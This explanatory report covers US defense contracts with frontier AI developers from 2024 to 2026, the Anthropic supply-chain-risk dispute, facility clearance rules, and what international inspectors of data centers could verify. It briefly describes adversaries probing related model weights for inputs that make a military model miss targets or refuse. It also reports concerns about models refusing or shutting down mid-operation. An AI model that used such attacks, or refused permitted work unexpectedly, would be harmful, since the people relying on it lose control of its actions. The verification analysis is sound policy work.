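# Classified defense contracts at commercial frontier AI companies and the inspection of their facilities

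## What classified work is and what an inspector would ask to see

Since 2024, the US Department of Defense (DoD), which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, has contracted with frontier developers, including OpenAI and Google. These companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and their models now run on military networks that hold secret and top-secret information. They also own or rent some of the world's largest data centers. If governments ever agreed to limit AI development, inspectors would have to visit those data centers to check that the parties were complying, a process usually called verification.

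If an inspector from another country or an international body asks to enter an American data center whose owner also does secret work for the Pentagon, the US government may refuse on the ground that the visit would expose national security information. The refusal may be honest, but it could also be a convenient excuse, since several of the largest AI companies now do enough secret work to make it sound plausible. Judging the refusal requires knowing what the secret work is, where it happens, and how much the inspector needs to see.

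### Classification and the Impact Levels

The US has three levels of classification, based on how much harm a leak would do. Under the presidential order on classification, published on GovInfo, an official may mark information top secret if its release could reasonably be expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. For secret, the damage must be "serious", and for confidential, any damage is enough. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage. That rule binds American officials and gives a foreign inspector no rights, but it suggests that a fair test of a refusal is whether someone can say specifically what the visit would expose.

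People need a security clearance to handle classified information. A company site needs a facility clearance, which is the government's decision that the site may have access to such information. The clearance comes with security duties.

The Pentagon has a separate scale for cloud computing, the Impact Levels, which grade the computing environment by the information it may hold. *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, a set of slides from the Pentagon's information systems agency (DISA), starts the scale at Level 2, for material anyone may see, such as public websites. Level 4 covers "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. Level 5 adds unclassified national security systems, and Level 6 covers classified information up to secret. The DoD's later guide for cloud providers (2025) has headings for the same four levels but none for a Level 7. Officials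 still use that label, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems".

The line between Levels 5 and 6 matters here because military use of AI is often unclassified. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini model, for data that was sensitive but unclassified. A soldier who drafted a memo on that version was doing military work but not classified work. According to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, Andrew Mapes, a senior Pentagon AI official, said the department meant to extend the platform from Level 5 to Levels 6 and 7. In May 2026 the Pentagon cleared eight companies' AI for Levels 6 and 7, and from then on much of the industry served secret networks.

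Classified networks are normally air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the public internet. A model enters as a set of files, through a guarded transfer point or on physical media, and people inside run it on computers there. Their questions and the model's answers stay inside. Some commercial cloud companies run whole groups of data centers this way, called secret-level cloud regions. Monitoring equipment inside such a network cannot simply send data to an inspector outside it. But the company's ordinary data centers should hold no record of what the military asked the model, so a visit to them should not reveal it.

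### Training a model and running it

In training, thousands of chips connected by very fast network links process enormous amounts of data for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Running the model, called inference, means loading the finished weights onto chips and answering requests. One copy needs far fewer chips than training did. Because the weights are a large file, any number of copies can run in different places at once, some in a commercial data center and some on an air-gapped network.

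An agreement to slow or cap AI development would probably target large training runs first, because they produce most new capabilities. The Pentagon's May 2026 announcement was about deploying models that already exist. If training and classified deployment happen at different sites, an inspector interested in training may have no reason to visit the classified one.

A developer might train a model further on classified data, and the resulting weights could then contain secrets. Running a model can also be hard to distinguish from training it, because much current training consists of letting a model attempt problems and rewarding its successes. A hall full of chips described as running a model may therefore be training it, and an inspector could not rely on the host's word about which was happening.

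### The company, the model and the building

"Militarized" can describe a company, a model or a building, and the answer can differ for each.

A company is militarized to the extent that it has defense contracts, cleared staff and cleared offices, but these don't establish where its models are. Anthropic is the clearest case. It was the first AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified systems, Federal News Network reported. After a dispute over how the military could use them, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk". Military users were slow to give up its tools, and in May 2026 the National Security Agency was reportedly using a newer Anthropic model despite the administration's attempted ban, according to Breaking Defense.

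The model is militarized if intelligence analysts use the same weights as the public. Sometimes the military gets a government version that is hosted differently or refuses requests more or less readily, but the underlying weights may be largely or wholly the same. A government's best argument for keeping inspectors out of a building with no classified room is that a rival could copy the weights there and study them for weaknesses in a tool the US military relies on. This is a good argument against handing over weights, but a weak one against counting chips, which reveals nothing about the weights.

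The public rules point toward separating the halls and chips used for classified work from commercial ones, though how separate they must be is less clear. Coalfire's *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6*, a blog post from a security firm, says that every physical location hosting Level 6 data must provide dedicated cloud infrastructure, and that such a provider therefore does not count as "commercial". Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* likewise refers customers to location and separation requirements in the Pentagon's guide. But "dedicated" could mean a separate fenced campus or a locked hall down the corridor from a commercial one. A vendor's summary can't settle which, though that is what matters most to an inspector arriving at the site.

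A developer may have hundreds of cleared employees and a model on top-secret networks, yet train its next model in a hall that has never held a classified file. If the state refused an inspection of that hall, it would be because of who owns it. A data center landlord with no AI contract of its own may have a tenant whose equipment only people with a clearance may approach, and the state could then refuse an inspection because of what is in the hall.

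### What an inspector might ask for

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, identifies computing power as one of the most promising places to start verification. The brief represents the board's own views, not the UN's. Frontier AI depends on computing power, which sits in large installations that are hard to hide. Unlike ideas or data, it can be usefully counted. Few companies have enough of it, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

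The Board's list of things to verify includes the number, location and energy consumption of chips in use, what data went into training, whether a developer followed its declared safety procedures, and whether a system was used in a particular field (the Board's examples include the military). The Board does not rank these by intrusiveness. The table roughly orders the requests an inspector might make at a site, from least to most revealing.

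| Request | What the inspector would learn | What else it could reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip counts | Whether the number and type of chips match what the owner declared | The site's total capacity |
| Power and network records | How hard the chips are working, and whether their links could support a large training run | When activity rises and falls, including any surge in a crisis |
| Workload logs | Which jobs ran, for how long, and whether they look like training | The names of customers and the pattern of their work |
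| Code and weights | How the developer built the model, and how it behaves under test | The product itself, which anyone with a copy can run |
| Staff interviews | Whether the records are honest and what they leave out | Anything the employee knows, including about other sites |

Whether interviews or weights should come last is open to argument. Many companies would put weights last, because an interview is easy to arrange, whereas a stolen copy of the weights can't be recovered. Interviews come last here because a cleared engineer's memory can't be covered the way equipment can. A less intrusive version is legal protection for whistleblowers, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board counts as a form of verification and which lets employees choose when to speak.

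Weights are also less useful to an inspector than their sensitivity suggests. The Board points out that researchers cannot yet read a model's inner workings reliably enough to prove anything about them to another party. An inspector can instead test how the model behaves, which the owner can allow without handing over a copy.

A government could object even to requests at the bottom of the ladder, such as a chip count. The Board describes a "transparency-security tradeoff" that is sharpest where basic facts, such as location or computing capacity, could reveal something strategic. The objection looks weak for an ordinary commercial hall, because companies freely advertise the size of their data centers. It looks much stronger for a hall that serves an intelligence agency, because the number of chips would help reveal how much the agency can do.

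Closing even a small classified area can spoil a very modest inspection unless the host offers other evidence about what is inside. An inspector who counts the chips in nine halls and finds the tenth locked does not know the total, which may be the one thing the agreement limits. The Board raises a similar worry about developers who rent capacity in another jurisdiction to get around checks. Arms inspectors handle closed areas through managed access, in which the host may cover equipment or close rooms but has to satisfy the inspector in another way.

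### Where international inspection stands in December 2026

The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that the EU, the US and China all already have laws or initiatives under which oversight bodies audit AI companies. In those cases an authority checks companies under its own jurisdiction, which is very different from admitting a rival's inspectors.

The US and Chinese governments, whose consent would matter most, have so far only talked. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at their May 2026 summit, and Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the talks planned for the autumn as the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. On September 20, in Manhattan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events.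 Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that he presented this as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty. The Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the discussion. Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency", which is about as close as the public record of those talks comes to mentioning verification.

During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to the proposal. They agreed on a channel for incidents and set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange due by November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both points from the Chinese side. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military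 crisis communications, but it reported no major breakthroughs.

Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) observed that the White House did not define an incident. Two days before the Shenzhen summit in November, EconoTimes still could not find a public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

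With an alert channel, unlike an inspection, each government decides what to report, and the other has no way to find out what it left out. American officials seem to prefer this. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote in a post quoted by Stan that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) cited that remark while reporting Bessent's plans for the November dialogue, which included exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release. The two governments could share testing methods without letting each other check their models.

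After the Shenzhen summit of November 19, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) is vaguer. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but it includes no specific commitment about military decisions. Trump spoke against global regulation of AI the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

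These accounts of the September and November meetings describe a dialogue, an alert channel and a principle about human control. None describes a right for either country to enter the other's data centers, so between these two governments the refusal imagined at the start is still hypothetical. The military principle about human control would also be unusually hard to inspect. Counting chips would not help, because an inspector would have to watch how a command uses its models on classified networks, where a state has its strongest reasons to refuse access. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and AsiaOne listed tariffs as the unfinished business for that meeting.

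## The Pentagon's contracts with frontier AI companies, 2024 to 2026

### Early routes onto classified networks

OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses of its models until the company deleted the ban in January 2024. A year later Google dropped a similar pledge not to apply its AI to surveillance or to technologies meant mainly to injure people, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

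Meta's license for Llama had forbidden military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for US defense agencies and their contractors. Because anyone can download Llama's weights, a contractor could run a Llama model on computers cleared for classified work without Meta learning which building they were in.

The same month, Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir, a defense software company, and Amazon's cloud business to offer its model, Claude, to intelligence and defense agencies. The military began using Claude in connection with its operations in 2024, according to an appeals court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* reported that Claude came into classified work through Palantir.

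OpenAI's models had a similar route to classified use through Microsoft, whose cloud service for them received approval for the highest classification level in early 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). But in early March 2026, the blogger thezvi wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Claude was still the only large language model successfully deployed on classified networks.

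Both routes relied on cloud and software companies that already did classified work, so an AI developer could have a model on a secret network without owning any classified computers.

The fullest public account of Anthropic's government work is in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in a lawsuit discussed below. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon's security agency granted Anthropic its own Top Secret facility clearance. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a government version of Anthropic's model Claude, through partners' platforms. Claude's June 2025 cloud authorization extended only to Impact Levels 4 and 5, which are for unclassified work.

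### The 2025 prototype agreements

In June 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million. On July 14 it announced awards of the same size to Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. All four were prototype agreements, which fund trial systems outside ordinary procurement rules. According to CDAO (2025), they were meant to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering a single question. The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts* reported that the agreements were to run for two years.

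The Pentagon may spend up to $200 million under each agreement but has no duty to spend any of it. The four agreements add up to $800 million only if the CDAO exercises every option, which Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* noted was not guaranteed. Even at the maximum, OpenAI would receive about $100 million a year, or 1% of the $10 billion in annualized revenue it had reported that June. A frontier training site costs billions of dollars, so it is very unlikely that these agreements financed one.

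Little else was public until September 2026, when The Intercept published its findings from more than 400 pages of contract documents. It had obtained them through a freedom of information lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The documents cover the four 2025 agreements and later amendments, and the government had heavily redacted many of the pages.

All four agreements contain an "information sharing" provision. Under it, the Pentagon could give the companies test datasets for military uses, its plans for adopting AI, and briefings on missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". The companies would brief the Pentagon on how well their models performed and where the technology was heading, and comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. Google was also to give officials classified and unclassified briefings on how adversaries use AI.

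The companies also agreed to send engineers and policy experts to tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. They would run exercises to forecast risks and imagine threats, so that their next models would not surprise the Pentagon. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. Her objection applies equally to an inspection that relies on a company's own declarations.

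The Pentagon hoped all this would allow "iterative refinement" of the companies' models for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, concluded that company engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The areas named in the agreements partly support her conclusion. But many of the listed tasks are seminars and briefings, and the list of what the Pentagon could share doesn't show what it actually shared.

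"Iterative refinement" is probably the most important phrase in the documents for an inspector, but it is ambiguous. It could mean adjusting the instructions and software around a finished model, which engineers can do on the classified network, or it could mean changing the model's weights. In the lawsuit, Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed Claude model is static and that improving it means training a new model to replace it. If the other companies' models work the same way, military feedback would shape training runs wherever the developer normally trains. A commercial hall might then be producing a model partly to military requirements, even though no classified file had ever entered it. Whether that happened isn't public.

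The amendments added more deliverables, the items a company must supply. The government redacted the descriptions of these items, citing both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. These are very different reasons, since a trade secret can be valuable to a company without having any bearing on national security.

### The break with Anthropic

Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over contract terms. In the fall of 2025, they began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and it argued that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI makes possible.

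The Pentagon's best argument was that elected leaders and the officers under them decide how to fight within the law, and a supplier that can forbid a lawful operation takes over part of that decision. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. Anthropic replied that it had never tried to veto a particular operation and would help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted to switch.

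The Intercept describes the failed deal as covering classified networks, but the court order describes talks about GenAI.mil, which was then still unclassified. Both may be right, given the plan to extend GenAI.mil to the classified Levels 6 and 7.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to comply. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later observed that these threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

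Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He formally designated the company on March 3 under two laws. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying the decision, emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

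Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government largely abandoned that claim in court. By the time Lin ruled, both sides accepted that Anthropic only hands the model over, to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. Once the model is running, Anthropic cannot change it, switch it off or see what the military asks it. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before anyone uses it.

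thezvi gave a different picture in March, with Anthropic engineers able to monitor queries and with filters that could block requests. The court record is better evidence, because it rests on declarations that the government had every reason to contest, while thezvi relied partly on unnamed sources. Under that record, Claude Gov's monitoring only assigns risk scores to prompts. It can't intervene, and Anthropic can't read the scores.

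So Anthropic's own servers should hold no record of the military's questions. Amodei appeared to confirm this when Bloomberg News asked whether the company's tools had played a part in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he did not know. An inspector would therefore learn very little from Anthropic about how the military uses Claude.

### OpenAI's February agreement

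OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on February 27, hours after Anthropic's designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. OpenAI claimed nearly the same limits as Anthropic, though the two companies had taken very different positions in public. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

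The contract wording OpenAI published is looser than that list. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes". The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so the limit depends on rules the government writes. OpenAI argued that the contract fixes those rules as they stood at signing. thezvi reported that almost all the legal opinions he had seen contradicted this.

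After public criticism, OpenAI announced on March 2 that it and the Pentagon had added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sellers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on the new wording but had not yet signed it.

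Brad Carson, a former Army general counsel whose comments thezvi reprinted, thought the wording was an improvement if both sides acted in good faith, but he showed how a determined government lawyer could get around it. The lawyer could argue that searching purchased location records is not surveillance, because surveillance law defines the term narrowly as intercepting communications.

OpenAI expected to stay much closer to its deployed models than Anthropic had. It hosts them only in the cloud, runs and updates its own safety filters, and keeps engineers and safety researchers with security clearances "in the loop". The released contract, dated February 27, covers engineers embedded in the military to help staff install and use the system. They can work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, which are the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field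 such as cyberwarfare.

OpenAI presents this involvement as a safeguard, and it may well be one, since a company that can watch for misuse is more likely to stop it. But it also gives more of the company's staff access to classified information. Under Anthropic's arrangement, by contrast, the company handed over a file and learned little about what happened next. An OpenAI engineer who spends six months at a combatant command returns with classified knowledge, and a state could reasonably refuse to let a foreign inspector interview that engineer, even in an office that holds no classified documents.

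### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

One of the released documents, a version of OpenAI's contract labeled P00003, lists the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables. It defines these as models designed for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates", meaning that they seldom decline a request.

OpenAI and the Pentagon deny ever agreeing to this. OpenAI told The Intercept, for its article *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, that the document looked like an early Pentagon draft and that OpenAI had rejected the language. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase appears in no active contract with the company.

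The Intercept had some reason to doubt them. It had requested only final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version of P00003 that day. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the disputed text was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and said days later that the text was not the final version. The lawyer promised to provide the correct document but did not say when.

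The denials may be accurate. Agencies sometimes release the wrong file, and both parties to the contract now give the same account. Outsiders cannot check this without the contract's final text. The dispute does show that the Pentagon asked for such a model, because OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the language and OpenAI turned it down.

The February 27 version has the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the government redacted everything beneath it. OpenAI therefore seems to have agreed to some work on models for national security use, whatever the contract provides about refusals. If that work changed the weights, an inspector checking for undeclared training would want to know where the chips used for it were located.

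### The eight agreements of May 2026

The Pentagon's classified-network agreements of May 1 were with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department press release describes the permitted use as "lawful operational use". Michael said the Pentagon had learned that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

The eight companies have very different businesses. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX develop frontier models. SpaceX acquired the Grok models when it merged with xAI earlier in the year. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run large cloud businesses. Nvidia is best known for its chips, though it also releases models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Reflection, which former Google DeepMind researchers founded in 2024, had not yet announced a commercial product.

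Because of this mixture, counting the AI companies with classified contracts is a poor way to tell where classified computing happens. Google trains models and runs data centers, so its agreement could involve its own buildings, while OpenAI may supply a model that runs in someone else's. A company with an agreement to deploy also needs authorization to run on classified networks. DefenseScoop could not establish which of the eight companies already had that authorization and which were still working toward it, and the Pentagon did not answer its questions.

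### The courts and the removal of Claude

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had acted under two laws. In San Francisco, Lin blocked the government's measures while the case continued, and on August 27 she struck down the designation made under the first law. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and that its stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. That law concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a military system. The government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

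The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the second law. In April it declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having courts manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. At the May hearing, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

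Those two judges ruled for the Pentagon on September 25. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that they held it was reasonable to designate Anthropic after it refused to allow certain uses, and that they rejected its claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas warned that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. His concern still partly applies despite the finding that Anthropic has no remote access, because a model trained to refuse some requests could shut down without any action by its developer.

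On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would grant the request. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favored the government. For now, only one of the two designations stands.

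The two cases show how differently American judges can treat a security claim about an AI company, though neither was about inspection. Lin looked for a specific risk that the government's measures would avert and found none, which is similar to asking a state exactly what an inspector's visit would expose. The D.C. Circuit majority left much more of the judgment about the risk to the defense secretary. If US courts ever reviewed a refusal to admit inspectors, the outcome could depend heavily on which approach they took.

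The Pentagon meanwhile kept replacing Claude. A March 5 memorandum had given its offices 180 days, until about September 1, to remove Anthropic's products. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Work on Maven, Palantir's system for military intelligence and targeting, had moved months earlier. These figures come from Michael, who was central to the dispute.

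If he is roughly right, the military replaced Claude with ChatGPT and Grok in about six months, while the surrounding systems, including Palantir's software, stayed in use. This is what one would expect if the classified installation belongs to the government and its contractors and they can swap the model. It suggests that Anthropic's own data centers were never essential to the military system, though this may not be true of a company like Google or Microsoft that also supplies the computers.

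### What the documents reveal about physical sites

The public record is much more detailed on people and information than on buildings. The Intercept's reporting from the 400 pages doesn't identify any data center where a classified model runs, or establish whether such a data center shares a building with commercial customers. In its May announcement, the Pentagon said the eight companies will provide "resources" on classified networks, but not what the resources are or where they will be. Anthropic's facility clearance must apply to some site, but Lin's order doesn't name it, and a clearance could cover a few secure offices as easily as a data center.

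The clearest information about where classified work happens concerns OpenAI's engineers, who can work at military commands. In that case, the employees travel to classified information held in government buildings. The location of Google's classified briefings is less clear. Google's staff could give them at the Pentagon, or officials could come to a secure room in a Google office. Inspectors visiting Google would find a room closed to them only in the second case.

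Several redactions cover text that an inspector would most want to read. In OpenAI's February contract, the government withheld the text on refining Mission Models and the entire "System Oversight" section, which might explain who monitors the deployed models and from where. The documents The Intercept received for Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but that is weak evidence that those companies have no such terms, because the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks.

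## The view that the contracts already make these companies security sites

No US official appears to have argued in public that a Pentagon contract turns an AI company into a site closed to inspectors. The evidence does suggest such an argument, though, and in its strongest form it has four steps:

1. The military and the public use models from the same family, often with largely the same weights.
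2. An inspector who reads the weights, code or test results at a commercial site therefore learns how a military system works and where it fails.
3. Some of the company's staff hold clearances and receive classified briefings, and they carry what they know wherever they go.
4. The state therefore has a truthful reason to refuse the inspector, even at a data center that has never stored a secret file.

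According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in its bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". A rival with the weights of a closely related model could test millions of inputs on its own computers, unnoticed, to find ones that make the model miss a target or refuse to answer. Attacks that work on one model often work on its close relatives, so an air gap around the military's copy does not protect it from someone who has studied the commercial copy.

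### How a company gets a facility clearance

Despite its name, a facility clearance is mostly a decision about an organization rather than a building. The rules are in 32 CFR Part 117, the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), available on the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government contracting office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor a company for a clearance. The company must need classified information for a legitimate government purpose and be organized and located in the US. Its senior manager, its facility security officer and the head of its insider threat program all need personal clearances, and the last two must be US citizens.

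How much of the company the clearance covers depends on how the company is organized. Under the eCFR definition, the "entity" that gets the clearance may be an entire organization, a subsidiary or a single location. The headquarters needs a clearance at least as high as any branch's. The security agency decides whether to clear each branch office separately, and only if the branch needs access to classified information. A clearance for an office in San Francisco therefore does not automatically cover a data center in Texas.

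Even where the clearance covers the whole company, it "does not convey authority to store classified information". Storage requires a second approval, which depends on having suitable locks, alarms and procedures at the site. Some organizations never seek it. AUECO's *How to become a cleared facility* (2022), a presentation for university export control officers, suggested that a university's sponsor might host the classified work at the sponsor's own site. The university would still need a clearance, but a "non-possessing" one. An AI developer whose engineers do all their classified work on military premises could likewise have a Top Secret clearance without keeping any classified information in its own buildings.

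So the clearance alone is a poor reason to close a data center to inspectors. The state would have to show that the data center has its own approval to store classified material, or that inspectors would learn secrets there in some other way.

The rules also apply to people who don need classified information for their work if walls and doors can't keep them from seeing or hearing it. They would cover an inspector who had to cross an open classified hall to reach a commercial one, but not one who only walked past a locked door.

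### Which developers hold clearances

This is hard to find out because the rules bar a company from using its clearance in advertising. But a company may advertise jobs that require a personal clearance, so job postings are some of the best public evidence.

Anthropic's clearance is the best documented, because the company went to court. Its March 2026 complaint, reposted as *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, adds to Judge Lin's account by stating that the government had also cleared numerous Anthropic employees. The clearances of the company and its staff were still in place when it sued, days after Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk. It isn't public whether Anthropic still has its facility clearance. The security agency can end a clearance once a company no longer needs access, and by September the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to other suppliers.

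OpenAI almost certainly has a clearance or expects one soon. OpenAI's *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)* advertises a job running security for the company's work with "sensitive compartmented information", a tightly controlled category of intelligence, and for special access programs, which put extra restrictions on particularly sensitive projects. The manager would oversee setting up, accrediting and operating the secure rooms for this work. The job is in San Francisco or Washington, which suggests the rooms are in or near offices, and the advertisement doesn't mention a data center. OpenAI's *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO*, for a job in San Francisco, lists expert knowledge of Part 117 as a qualification.

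The evidence on xAI is similar. Its job posting *Facility Security Officer* advertised a post in Palo Alto and San Francisco that every cleared company must fill, though recruiting for it doesn't prove that xAI received a clearance. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had certified both Claude and xAI's Grok for its classified systems by March 2026. Another xAI job posting, *Member of Technical Staff*, describes engineers installing and repairing equipment at "classified compute facilities", which xAI probably couldn't do without a clearance.

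The best evidence that Google has a clearance is an inference from the rules. Its 2025 agreement calls for classified briefings, and the security agency must clear a company before the company or its employees can have access to classified information. If the briefings took place, some part of Google must have a clearance. But the agency assesses parents and subsidiaries separately, so the clearance could belong to a subsidiary that sells to the government rather than to the part of Google that trains models.

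### Foreign visitors and foreign owners

The rules don't keep foreigners out of every part of a cleared company, though they ought to if a clearance turned the whole company into a security site. The special procedure for foreign visitors in the eCFR covers visits that will involve disclosing classified information. The visitor's government, normally through its embassy, sends a request to the US government, which can approve it, deny it or decline to decide. After a denial, the company may still receive the visitor, as long as it discloses only information that is already public. An inspector would get little use from such a visit, since exact chip counts are rarely public.

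A visit with no classified purpose does not need to go through this procedure. Under Part 117, a Chinese inspector counting chips in a hall with no classified equipment would be in much the same position as a foreign customer on a tour. The company would have to monitor the visit. The industrial security rules would not prevent it, although export controls or other laws might.

Cleared companies may also employ people who are not US citizens. The companies must make every effort to keep these employees out of jobs that may require classified access, with rare exceptions for people whose skills a contract urgently needs. The US evidently believes that a company can protect its secrets while foreigners work elsewhere in the company, although an employee is easier to trust than an inspector who reports to a rival government.

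The security agency takes a similar approach to foreign owners. It looks for a foreign interest that could direct a company's affairs in a way that might expose secrets or disrupt a classified contract. It can then require anything from a board resolution to a proxy agreement, under which cleared US citizens control the foreign owner's votes. The company may also have to use special badges, escorts and separate work areas for noncitizens. With these protections, a foreign firm can own an entire business that handles American secrets, which is a much greater involvement than inspectors would have during a few days in one hall.

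The ownership rules could cause more trouble if inspectors could give orders. An international body that could halt a training run would have some power over the company's operations, unlike inspectors who only count and report. Halting work on a military model could also disrupt a classified contract.

Even a modest inspection would be hindered by an obscure rule that bars the company from telling a foreign visitor how much access the government has authorized or what limits it has set. The rule is sensible when the visitor is a customer, but under managed access an inspector needs to know what the host has withheld in order to ask for other evidence. An inspection agreement would have to make an exception or have government escorts explain the limits.

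### What each request would expose

Most of the information that worries the state in the shared-model argument isn't classified. Only officials with written authority can classify information, and commercial weights do not become classified just because the military has a copy. But unclassified information can still help an enemy, so each request has to be judged by what it would reveal.

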